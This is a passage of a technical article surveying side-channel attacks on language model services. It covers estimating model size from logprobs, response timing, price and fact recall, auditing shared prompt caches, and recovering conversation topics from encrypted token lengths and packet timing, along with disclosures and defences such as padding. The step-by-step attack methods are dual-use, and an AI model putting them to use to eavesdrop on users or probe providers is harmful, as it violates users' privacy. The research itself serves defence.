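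Providers have better reasons to remove logprobs than keeping the model's width secret. Full probabilities help competitors train imitations, and they carry enough information about the preceding text to help reconstruct hidden prompts. But customers lose a lot when logprobs are removed. Someone who uses a model to sort emails can use the probability of each label to decide which emails a person should read, and a customer who records logprobs over time can notice when the model has changed.

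Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers needn't change their APIs. That seems right for the width and the last layer, since nobody has shown how to do damage with either. A provider that still wants to hide them could replace logit bias with a short list of forbidden tokens and add a little noise to the logprobs. Noise that changed the probability of "complaint" from 70.1% to 70.4% would hardly matter to the person sorting emails.

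## Response time, price and estimates of model size

Customers can still time responses if a provider stops returning logprobs. NightVision uses the delay before the first token to estimate how many layers a model has. Other investigators have estimated model size from prices, generation speed and how many obscure factual questions a model answers correctly. None of these methods has produced a dependable figure for a large closed model. Response time has been more useful for detecting caches.

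### What the delay consists of

A caller can measure time to first token by limiting the answer to one token and timing the whole response. Six things affect this time.

| Component | Effect on the delay | How a caller can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Adds a fairly steady amount | Subtract the delay for a one-token prompt |
| Queue | Varies with other customers' traffic | Repeat the request and drop extreme values |
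| Prompt length | Longer prompts take more computation | Choose the length |
| Model shape | More layers and a greater width take more computation | This is the unknown |
| Hardware | Faster chips, or more of them, shorten the computation | Time a known model on the same servers |
| Cache | Removes most of the work for a repeated beginning | Start every prompt with fresh random text |

Some providers also report their own processing time, which excludes network delay. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found these times in more than half of the APIs they tested, often in undocumented response headers.

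The size estimate depends on how prompt length affects the amount of computation. While processing a prompt, each layer transforms every token separately and also relates tokens to one another, a step called attention. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt length ℓ, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the computation for attention. For a model of width d, the computation grows as ℓd² for the separate transformations and ℓ²d for attention.

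Attention dominates only in long prompts. Ellis and colleagues use a rule under which it starts to dominate at about 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

### Estimating the number of layers

NightVision, which estimates a model's width from single logprobs, uses prompts long enough for attention to dominate. It models the delay as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, α is a fixed delay and β is a constant that depends on the speed of the hardware and software. The procedure has four steps:

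1. Time several open models with known L and d at 24 prompt lengths. At each length, send three warm-up requests and then 100 requests for a single token. Subtract the delay for a one-token prompt, drop the extreme values and average the rest.
2. Discard 12 of the lengths, mostly those too short for attention to dominate, and fit a straight line to the remaining data. This gives β and α.
3. Time the target model in the same way and find the slope of T against ℓ².
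4. Divide that slope by β and by the target's estimated width. The result is L.

Suppose a reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Its delay rises from 0.5 seconds at 16,000 tokens to 1.7 seconds at 32,000, an increase of 1.2 seconds. The target's delay rises from 1.4 to 4.4 seconds over the same range, an increase of 3 seconds, so its slope is 2.5 times as steep. Each slope equals βLd. If the target's width is 8,192, then

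L = 2.5 × 32 × 4,096 / 8,192 = 40

The fixed delay α cancels because only the increases matter, but β cancels only if both models run on equally fast servers. If the target's hardware is twice as fast, its β is half as large, and the same measured times would mean it has 80 layers.

Ellis and colleagues propose a correction for differences in hardware. NightVision times a group of other models on the target's servers, compares their typical slope with that of the reference models, and uses the ratio as the difference in speed. In tests across two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the A100, the average error was about 50%, similar to the error on a single type of chip.

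This correction requires several other models that run on the same servers as the target. It also assumes that the models on those servers have about the same average depth as the reference models. If every model on the target's servers had 80 layers and every reference model had 32, the procedure would count the extra depth as slower hardware and estimate 32 layers for the target.

Ellis and colleagues also ran each model on one chip and sent it one request at a time. A commercial provider usually splits a large model across several chips and processes many customers' requests together, and both practices change β. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on a calibrated server and that they haven't tested the method in varied serving environments.

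The formula also fails for some designs. In the Qwen3.5 family, some layers use a form of attention whose computation grows with ℓ instead of ℓ², so they add almost nothing to the slope. If only one layer in four used ordinary attention, a model with 32 layers would look like one with 8. NightVision therefore needs separate coefficients for this family, and an outsider would have to identify the family before using them.

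Measuring response times is cheap. For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 requests at each of the 24 lengths would use about 48 million prompt tokens, which would cost about $48 at $1 per million. Fewer samples give nearly the same slope, so NightVision sets aside only 10 million tokens for timing. Its median budget for the whole procedure is 40,000 times larger, and nearly all of it goes to estimating the model's width.

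### From layers to parameters

NightVision converts width and depth into a parameter count with a formula for models built like Llama:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2k + 3r)d² + (2L + 1)d

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The first term counts the weights in the two tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The second counts the weights inside the layers, where k is the share of attention components that have their own stored keys and values, and r is the width of each layer's inner network divided by d. The third counts the few weights used for normalisation.

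Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, with k = 1/4 and r = 3.5. The formula gives

- 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 1.051 billion for the two tables,
- 32 × 13 × 4,096² ≈ 6.979 billion for the layers, and
- 65 × 4,096 ≈ 0.0003 billion for normalisation.

The total is 8.03 billion, which matches the published size. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't an independent test, because NightVision takes its default values of k and r from this model. For Qwen3-8B, where r is 3, the defaults give 9.1 billion parameters even with the correct width and depth, compared with the true number of 8.19 billion.

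The error is much larger for mixture-of-experts models, because the formula has no term for the number of experts, the alternative networks within a layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, but the formula gives only 3.2 billion when it uses the model's true width and depth with the default ratios. NightVision can look up the right ratios for models in its registry, but an unknown closed model has no entry there.

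In the earlier example, doubling the hardware speed raised the depth from 40 to 80 layers. With Llama's vocabulary and ratios, that raises the parameter count from 37 billion to 72 billion. The measured slope fixes the product Ld, and most of the parameters are proportional to Ld², so an error in the width changes the parameter count by about the same percentage. If the width estimate is 23% too low, the depth estimate is about 30% too high and the parameter count about 23% too low.

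When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, the average error for models above 3 billion parameters was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, where the depth was off by 16% and the parameter count by 14%. Estimates for two Granite models were poor because these models accept at most 4,096 tokens, too few for attention to dominate. Below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%.

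With NightVision's own width estimates, the average errors at the largest budget were about 25% for depth and 65% for parameters. Oddly, the depth error was lower with these less accurate widths, possibly because the averages cover different models or because errors in the width and the slope partly cancelled. All of these figures come from open models on servers that the researchers controlled.

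### Detecting a prompt cache

A provider's cache could distort NightVision's timing measurements without causing a visible error. The test prompts repeat a fixed passage, so a longer prompt begins with the same text as a shorter one. If the service had cached its computation for that text, the delay would barely grow with prompt length, and the model would appear to have very few layers.

Gu and colleagues designed an audit to detect such caches. The simplest version sends a prompt several times and records the last delay, then compares many such delays with those for new prompts. Both groups of delays should follow the same distribution if the service has no cache, but the delays for repeated prompts should tend to be shorter if it does.

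The prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Common tokenizers split such text into one token per letter, so every prompt had the same length in tokens. The probability that two prompts share their first 15 letters by accident is below 1 in 10^25. The researchers collected 250 delays for each group in random order, so that a busy hour would affect both groups.

Gu and colleagues then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. If 80% of the repeated prompts but only 15% of the fresh ones finish within 300 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 65 percentage points. With 250 delays per group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 27 points once in 100 million tests. They used roughly this threshold, making it slightly stricter when they ran several tests on one service. A full test of a chat model used about 34 million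 tokens and cost at most $8.44.

Where repeated prompts got faster responses, the researchers changed the last 5% of the text to see whether a shared beginning was enough. They then sent the first prompt from one account and the second from another to find out who shared the cache. They audited 17 providers in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at eight of them.

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected |
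|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers |
| Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation |

The two results for single organisations matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, which supports the method. A negative result is weaker evidence. DeepSeek reports the number of cached tokens, and those counts confirmed that the researchers' prompts had hit its cache, but the delays showed no significant difference. The nine providers without a positive result may therefore have had caches too.

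One earlier request was enough to detect most of the caches, but text-embedding-3-small required 25 at both OpenAI and Azure. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services had several servers with separate caches and assigned requests to them at random. A prompt sent only once would then rarely be cached on the server that received the next request.

A cache shared by all customers can leak information about what they write. If a caller sends a text for the first time and the response is unusually fast, another customer may recently have sent a prompt with the same beginning. Detection accuracy was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short.

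Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct other people's prompts one token at a time, but they couldn't make it practical because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong guess makes all later guesses useless. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. A standard form with one blank for a name would be an easier target, since the attacker would already know most of the text.

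### What the cache disclosed about an embedding model

OpenAI had not published the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Models of this kind are mainly encoders or decoders. In an encoder, the intermediate results for each token depend on the whole text, so changing the last word changes all of them and the service can't reuse any. In a decoder, they depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the service can reuse the results for the beginning and compute only the new ending.

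Gu and colleagues found that the service responded faster to prompts that began the same way as earlier ones but ended differently. The output changed with the ending, so the service was not returning a stored answer for similar text. They concluded that the model, if it is a transformer, is a decoder rather than an encoder.

For identical prompts, the numbers in the fast responses also differed slightly from those in the normal ones, by about 0.00001 to 0.0001. The researchers suggest that the cache stores its results in a less precise number format. Some slow responses contained a third version of the numbers, perhaps because a different type of chip produced them. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

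Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the shared cache for its embedding model before the paper appeared.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents leaks between customers and keeps most of the savings in computation, because strangers rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. It doesn't hide the architecture, since an investigator can learn that from their own prompts. To hide the architecture, a provider would have to disable the cache or delay cached responses so that they take as long as uncached ones. With the delay, the provider still saves computation, but customers lose the faster responses.

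### Price and writing speed

A model's output speed gives a rough upper limit on its size. To produce each token, a server normally reads all the weights used for that token from memory. If the server's chips can together read 8 trillion bytes per second and the model generates 100 tokens per second, the server can read at most 80 billion bytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model has no more than 80 billion active parameters.

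An outsider has to guess most of the numbers in this calculation. If the provider stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit rises to 160 billion parameters. Some services also use a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. If an average pass yields three tokens, the limit rises further, to 480 billion. A slow model is not necessarily large, because the provider may be serving many customers at once on the same chips.

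Prices give another estimate of model size. Suppose several hosts sell an open model with 32 billion active parameters for $2.50 per million output tokens, and a closed model sells for $10. If the cost per token is proportional to the number of active parameters and both prices include the same profit margin, the closed model has 128 billion active parameters. If the closed model's ratio of price to cost is twice as high, the estimate drops to 64 billion. Competition tends to keep the open model's price near its cost, but a company that is the only seller of a popular model faces no comparable constraint.

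The research group Epoch AI combines speed, price and hardware costs in an approach known as inference economics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of two or more. That seems plausible, given how much a single wrong assumption changes the results above. Comparing successive models from one provider may be safer than estimating absolute size, though a price cut can reflect cheaper hardware or a business decision as easily as a smaller model.

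### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li estimates a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts instead of from metadata. Better training can improve a small model's reasoning, but a model can't deduce the year in which a little-known museum opened, so it has to store it. A year chosen from 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. A model that knows more such facts therefore needs more parameters.

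The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Li dropped 89 of them as ambiguous or wrong. Many of the questions ask for the year an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one work, colleague or employer. Li set the difficulty by giving each question to six models of increasing size and noting the smallest that answered it correctly.

Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This gives a simple way to compare two models:

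N_B / N_A = 10^((A_B − A_A) / 15.9)

Here N is the number of parameters and A is the accuracy in percent. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 61.9% correctly. The difference of 20.7 points implies that GPT-5.5 is about 20 times as large. Li estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8.

However, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably far too low. The older Claude Opus 4.5 came out at 892 billion parameters. Li attributes the apparent shrinkage to refusals, because the newer models more often decline to answer obscure questions, and the test counts a refusal the same as not knowing. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, the refusal rate on questions at the fifth level of difficulty rose from 15% to 85%, and the overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. For models like these, the test gives at best a lower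 bound.

To check the method, Li left out one open model at a time, fitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, so a typical estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 68 or 148 billion. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The worst estimates included about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

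Li's 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to only eight points of accuracy. A moderate change in how often a model refuses to answer could change its accuracy by that much.

The method is a useful check on estimates from timing and price because server speed, queues, caches and profit margins don't affect it. Refusals and the choice of training data do, but they don't affect response time in the same way. If both approaches gave the same answer for a closed model, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between two estimates from the same method. They would still share one weakness, since both assume that closed models resemble the open ones used for calibration.

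Estimates based on factual knowledge and on writing speed also measure different quantities when the model is a mixture of experts. Li found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did. Writing speed depends mostly on active parameters. An estimate of 2 trillion parameters from facts and one of 100 billion from speed could therefore both be right. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about 33 times as many total parameters as active ones.

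### Conflicting estimates for GPT-5.5

Li first published the method in April 2026 and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and got about 1.5 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published the true number.

| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (parameters) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | Factor of 3.0 either way |
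| Sturb and LawrenceC | About 1.5 trillion | Factor of 5.7 either way |
| Li's reply, with ten different settings | 1.9 to 10.4 trillion | None given |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the test scores wrong answers. The first version subtracted a point for each one. A small model that answered 10% of a level's questions correctly and 60% wrongly would score −50% on that level. The paper said such negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and made accuracy appear to grow more slowly with size.

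Extending the line beyond the open models makes that difference very large. With the zero floor, a model scoring 20 points above a known model was estimated to be about 23 times as large. Without the floor, the factor was about 5. In Li's own recalculation, removing the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong. For example, some asked about researchers who shared a name with other people in their field, and one about the founding of Oxford had several defensible answers. They treat the large change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

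A good fit to models of known size doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for models larger than any of them. Li at first chose the settings that best fit the open models. The best-fitting settings in Li's list gave 8.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, but Sturb and LawrenceC found others that fitted slightly better and gave much lower estimates for closed models.

Li accepted most of the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version doesn't penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. This change doesn't fully explain the new figure, because scoring without a penalty gave 7.6 trillion in Li's reply. Li also reports that removing the ambiguous questions changes individual estimates by less than 5%, so other revisions to the questions, the scoring or the set of calibration models must account for most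 of the drop to 4.7 trillion.

Some of Li's findings held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed that newer open models are no better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size, so models from different years can share one calibration line. But the calibration set includes only three open models with a trillion parameters or more: two Kimi models at about 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. The current estimate for GPT-5.5 is therefore nearly three times the size of the largest model used for calibration.

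## How this differs from network traffic analysis

Anyone who can watch a caller's connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can also time the responses. This observer does network traffic analysis, drawing conclusions from the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets without reading their content. The technique is older than language models. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that people who hide their browsing with a VPN or the Tor network may still reveal which sites they visit, because encrypted traffic keeps distinctive patterns. Researchers have applied the technique to chatbots since 2024.

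### Five questions

| Question | Inference from API metadata | Network traffic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who observes? | A customer with an account, or a user in their own session | Someone on the network path |
| What can they read? | Decrypted fields, as well as response times | Packet sizes, times and directions, and usually the server's address |
| Do they choose the input? | Yes | Usually not |
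| What do they learn? | Parts of the provider's system | The topic or content of another person's conversation |
| Which defence works? | Removing or blurring fields | Padding, grouping or delaying packets |

The second question separates the two kinds of analysis most reliably. A caller's software holds the connection's encryption keys, so the caller can read every field, while an eavesdropper can't read any. The answers to the other questions have exceptions. A caller who times a shared prompt cache can learn something about other customers' prompts, and an eavesdropper can sometimes identify the model that is answering.

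Browser developer tools show users their own responses after the browser has decrypted them, so the ChatGPT search queries visible there are API metadata, like the ChatGPT router fields. These tools cause a lot of confusion, partly because the panel that lists a page's requests is usually titled "Network". Search Engine Journal describes the field containing the queries as part of "the raw network traffic" between the website and OpenAI's servers.

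A packet capture program on the same computer might record that 312 encrypted bytes arrived at a certain millisecond, but it would not show a field called search_model_queries or any text inside it. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could record the same bytes.

### Token lengths from packet sizes

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, hides a message's contents but not its length. The encrypted size is the original size plus a constant. This matters for chatbots because most of them stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it.

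Suppose a service sends one message per token, with 100 bytes of fixed overhead, and the answer is "I have an itchy rash." The messages might be 101, 105, 103, 106, 105 and 101 bytes long. An eavesdropper who subtracts 100 from each gets the number of characters in each token, including the space before a word: 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1. Some services instead repeat the whole answer so far in every message. There, the eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from the next one's and gets the same list.

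In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found this leak in 11 of 16 AI services, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude, and suspected it in three more. Only Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot appeared free of it.

A list of lengths doesn't determine the text. In "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 candidates for the first gap and 905 for the second, which makes nearly 800,000 possible sentences. They therefore trained language models to guess the most plausible text:

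1. They split the list of lengths wherever a token had only one character, because such a token is almost always punctuation. They merged pieces of fewer than ten tokens with the next piece.
2. One model translated the first segment's lengths into words. It had its own training because chatbots tend to open their answers with stock phrases.
3. A second model translated each later segment, using the reconstruction of the previous one as context.
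4. For every segment, they generated several versions and kept the one in which the model had the most confidence.

The training data came from about 570,000 published conversations with GPT-4. Weiss and colleagues then reconstructed 10,000 other GPT-4 answers from their token lengths and scored how close each reconstruction was in meaning to the original, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Result | First segment | Whole answer |
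|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5, which they count as a success | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Similarity above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's summary claims that the method reconstructed 29% of responses and found the topic of 55%, but those figures apply to first segments, and the results for whole answers are much lower. The threshold for success is also generous. In one example, the real answer said alcohol can harm liver function, and the reconstruction, which scored 0.66, said it can harm sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would learn that the conversation was about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about the user's concern.

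These tests used token lengths taken from stored text, without network errors. The researchers also demonstrated the method on captured traffic from ChatGPT and Copilot, where a service may group several tokens into one packet, making individual token lengths harder to determine.

### Timing differences from faster decoding

An eavesdropper can learn something from packet timing even when packet sizes are useless, because many services take longer to generate some tokens than others. One cause is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to check. The service sends several tokens in quick succession if the large model accepts them, but has to discard the rest of the draft and continue from there if the large model rejects one. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than unpredictable text.

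Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, first looked for this effect by timing their own requests to three versions of GPT-4. The June 2023 version was equally fast on easy and hard tasks. A later preview was 10% faster on easy tasks, such as counting to 100, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. At this stage they were ordinary API callers, and they had learned something about how OpenAI served the model, but not which decoding method it used.

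Carlini and Nasr then acted as the eavesdropper. The user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, and a program trained on the timing of both requests guessed which one it was. It was right 94.7% of the time for GPT-3.5. For Claude 3 Opus it was at first right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. But every token came in a block of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size showed how many tokens it contained. Once they used the packet sizes to correct the timing, they could tell the two requests apart every time.

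An eavesdropper rarely knows that a user will send one of two exact messages. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used packet times and sizes to distinguish medical questions from programming questions. They classified 79% of GPT-4 answers and 82% of GPT-4o answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. For stories in ten languages, they identified the language about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. For open models that use speculative decoding or similar methods, they distinguished the same two topics correctly in 89.5% to 99.8% of longer conversations.

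The timing patterns can also go out of date. When Carlini and Nasr trained on one day's data and kept testing for a month, success remained high with Claude, declined gradually with GPT-4, and suddenly fell to chance with GPT-3.5. They suspect OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-3.5.

In another experiment the eavesdropper controls part of the input, as a company would if its app added text to a user's message and sent both to a language model. The company can't see the message or the answer, but it can time the answer. Carlini and Nasr hid a number from 1 to 1,000 in the message and had the app add a question about whether the first digit was, say, 7. They worded the question so that the small drafting model always answered "no" while the large model nearly always answered correctly. When the digit was 7, the large model rejected the draft, so the second token came later than when the two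 models agreed.

A plain question produced the telltale delay only 56% of the time. After ten rounds of automatic rewording, the best version produced it 97% of the time, and repeating the procedure for each digit would narrow down the number. Carlini and Nasr tested this only on open models whose drafting model they had chosen, so their result doesn't show that someone could read numbers from a commercial chatbot this way.

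### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft asked whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from a lot of other traffic. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. To keep caching from affecting the timing, they inserted random extra spaces so that no two copies were the same.

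The researchers then trained three types of program to distinguish the topic from the background by the sequence of packet sizes and times. They held back 20 of the 100 wordings for testing. Each program's score combined precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the program flags. The score reaches 100% if a program flags every conversation on the topic and no others.

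The best program scored 97% or more for 17 of the 28 models. Two of the three program types averaged about 97% using packet sizes alone, compared with around 70% using times alone. Scores were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For the same 17 models, they projected a precision of 100% while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. This result makes mass surveillance look practical, but it rests on little data. Their figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 background questions, so a projected precision of 100% means that none of these caused a false alarm.

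If the true false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, a test with 2,300 background questions would still produce no false alarms about one time in ten. In real traffic with 10,000 background conversations for every target, that rate would produce ten false alarms per target. With a recall of 20%, only about 2% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise caution. The high scores show that the traffic contains information about the topic, but the false-alarm rate in a real network remains uncertain.

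### What padding leaves exposed

Services usually respond to these findings with padding. They add a field containing a random string to every streamed message, so that the message's size no longer reveals the token's length. Cloudflare did this in March 2024 after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. Carlini and Nasr wrote later that year that all services had fixed the length leak, but this seems too broad, because McDonald and Bar Or could still identify their target topic from OpenAI's packet sizes alone, scoring more than 98% for GPT-4o mini.

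The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences that August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

McDonald and Bar Or compared three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that was hardest to protect:

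| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

The scores remain high because random padding hides the length of single tokens but not the length of the answer. If the service adds between 0 and 20 characters to each of 200 tokens, the total padding will be about 2,000 characters, give or take 86, so an answer of 800 characters is still easy to tell from one of 1,600. Padding also doesn't change the number of packets. Even the trick that Carlini and Nasr used on Claude would still work with this amount of padding, since packets with one, two or three blocks of 150 bytes would grow to at most 170, 340 or 510 bytes and remain in separate groups.

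Padding doesn't affect timing either. In the main experiment, timing alone gave scores of 77% to 82% for the version of GPT-4o mini on which the researchers later tested padding. They still think that attacks on padded traffic are probably impractical with current techniques. This is plausible for surveillance of a rare topic, where a small increase in false alarms makes the results useless. It is less reassuring for someone an eavesdropper already suspects, because then the topic is no longer rare and the eavesdropper can combine evidence from many conversations.

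Grouping tokens worked better for most other models, and groups of five or more removed most of the risk. But group size alone doesn't guarantee protection, since Alibaba's Qwen models already sent four or five tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99% against them.

More recently, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and sorted them into six categories of request, such as summarising, programming and mathematics. A program that used only packet data chose the right category in 76.7% of cases on average. One difference was that, with the same model, the gaps between packets tended to be longer for some categories than for others. Padding would not change those gaps.

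The researchers ran the models on their own server, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the padded services of OpenAI or Microsoft. In their other experiment, several AI agents worked together on a task, and the pattern of repeated requests to the model identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. This points to a problem that padding single messages can't solve, because an agent that plans, calls a tool and asks the model again produces a series of exchanges, and adding random strings to the messages doesn't change the number of exchanges.

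### The same rhythm for both observers

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used the time gaps between tokens to identify the model instead of the topic. They had in mind a customer whose reseller claims to offer its own advanced model but secretly forwards every request to a well-known provider and blocks questions about the model's identity. The reseller can't hide the timing of the tokens as easily.

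On a single graphics card, the average gap grew with the size of the model:

| Model | Parameters | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 2.9 ms |
| Gemma 1 | 2 billion | 3.1 ms |
| Phi 3 | 3.8 billion | 4.2 ms |
| Phi 3.5 | 3.8 billion | 4.4 ms |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 7.0 ms |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 9.9 ms |

Alhazbi and colleagues collected this signal in two ways. For models on their own computer, they read the created_at field, which records when the server produced each token. For models across a network, they recorded packets and ignored the content. They used this second method for ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which they accessed through the companies' websites. A caller can use either method, but an eavesdropper, who can only record packets, gets nearly the same gaps between tokens.

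The gaps survive the journey because a steady network delay cancels out. If token i leaves the server at time t_i and arrives after a fixed delay l and a random delay e_i, the gap that an observer measures is

(t_{i+1} + l + e_{i+1}) − (t_i + l + e_i) = (t_{i+1} − t_i) + (e_{i+1} − e_i)

The random part of the delay can be larger than the gap between tokens, but averaging the gaps over a whole answer also cancels every random delay except the first and last. If each arrival time scatters by 5 milliseconds, the average gap over 200 tokens is off by only about 0.04 milliseconds, which in principle is precise enough to distinguish Phi 3 from Phi 3.5. Computing the average requires the number of tokens, which a caller can usually look up in the usage record. An eavesdropper has to estimate it from the packets, which is harder if the service groups tokens.

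Alhazbi and colleagues computed 36 features, such as bursts and the regularity of the gaps, from half-second windows and trained a neural network on them. They report that it could still identify the commercial models on a different day, from a different network and through a VPN.

Timing identifies a model running on particular hardware. On an ordinary processor, the small models' timing gaps were 20 to 140 milliseconds instead of 3 to 10. If a provider buys faster chips, the timing changes even when the model stays the same, and an observer would then need new reference data. The sudden change Carlini and Nasr saw with GPT-3.5 suggests this can happen within weeks.

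Alhazbi and colleagues also make the doubtful assumption that a dishonest reseller wouldn't disguise the timing because customers would notice the slower service. Carlini and Nasr calculated that sending one token every 80 milliseconds would delay each token by only 4 to 13 milliseconds on average, and few people reading an answer would notice.

Pouryousef and colleagues also identified models from encrypted traffic, with 97.7% accuracy for ten open models. In that test, every model received the same prompt, and the correct answer was always one of the ten. Accuracy fell when they reworded the prompts. Unlike an eavesdropper, who depends on what the user writes, an API caller can choose a prompt and repeat it.

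### Why each defence stops only one observer

Suppose a service pads its messages with a field called p. The end of the answer about the rash might then look like this before encryption:

```
{"token": " rash", "p": "k3Qz8w"}
{"token": ".", "p": "Yd0aRu41mBx"}
```

The first message is 33 bytes long and the second 34, so an eavesdropper can no longer tell that the second token is shorter. The caller's program decrypts both messages, reads the tokens and ignores the random string in p. It could just as easily read a model name, a stop reason or a logprob if the service had included one. Random strings of any length would not have hidden the name of ChatGPT's safety model from the users who found it.

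Removing logprobs stops callers from getting the numbers they need to work out a model's width. It doesn't stop an eavesdropper, who could never read those numbers and can still observe token lengths and the gaps between packets. Removing logprobs might even help the eavesdropper a little, because their values vary in length (−0.349 takes up fewer characters than −12.80417) and this variation acts as accidental padding.

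| Change by the provider | Effect on a caller | Effect on an eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | None | Hides the lengths of single tokens |
| No logprobs or logit bias | Prevents the calculations that depend on them | None |
| No internal names in responses | Hides the components they point to | None |
| Larger groups of tokens | Blurs the gaps between tokens | Blurs the gaps and token lengths |
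| Constant sending rate | Hides the gaps between tokens | Hides the gaps between tokens |

A constant sending rate affects both observers because both can time the messages. Carlini and Nasr propose that a service send one message at fixed intervals, using an empty message when no token is ready. Sending one every 10 milliseconds would cause practically no noticeable delay for users but would increase traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10%. The empty messages would have to be as large as the real ones, or an observer could tell them apart by size.

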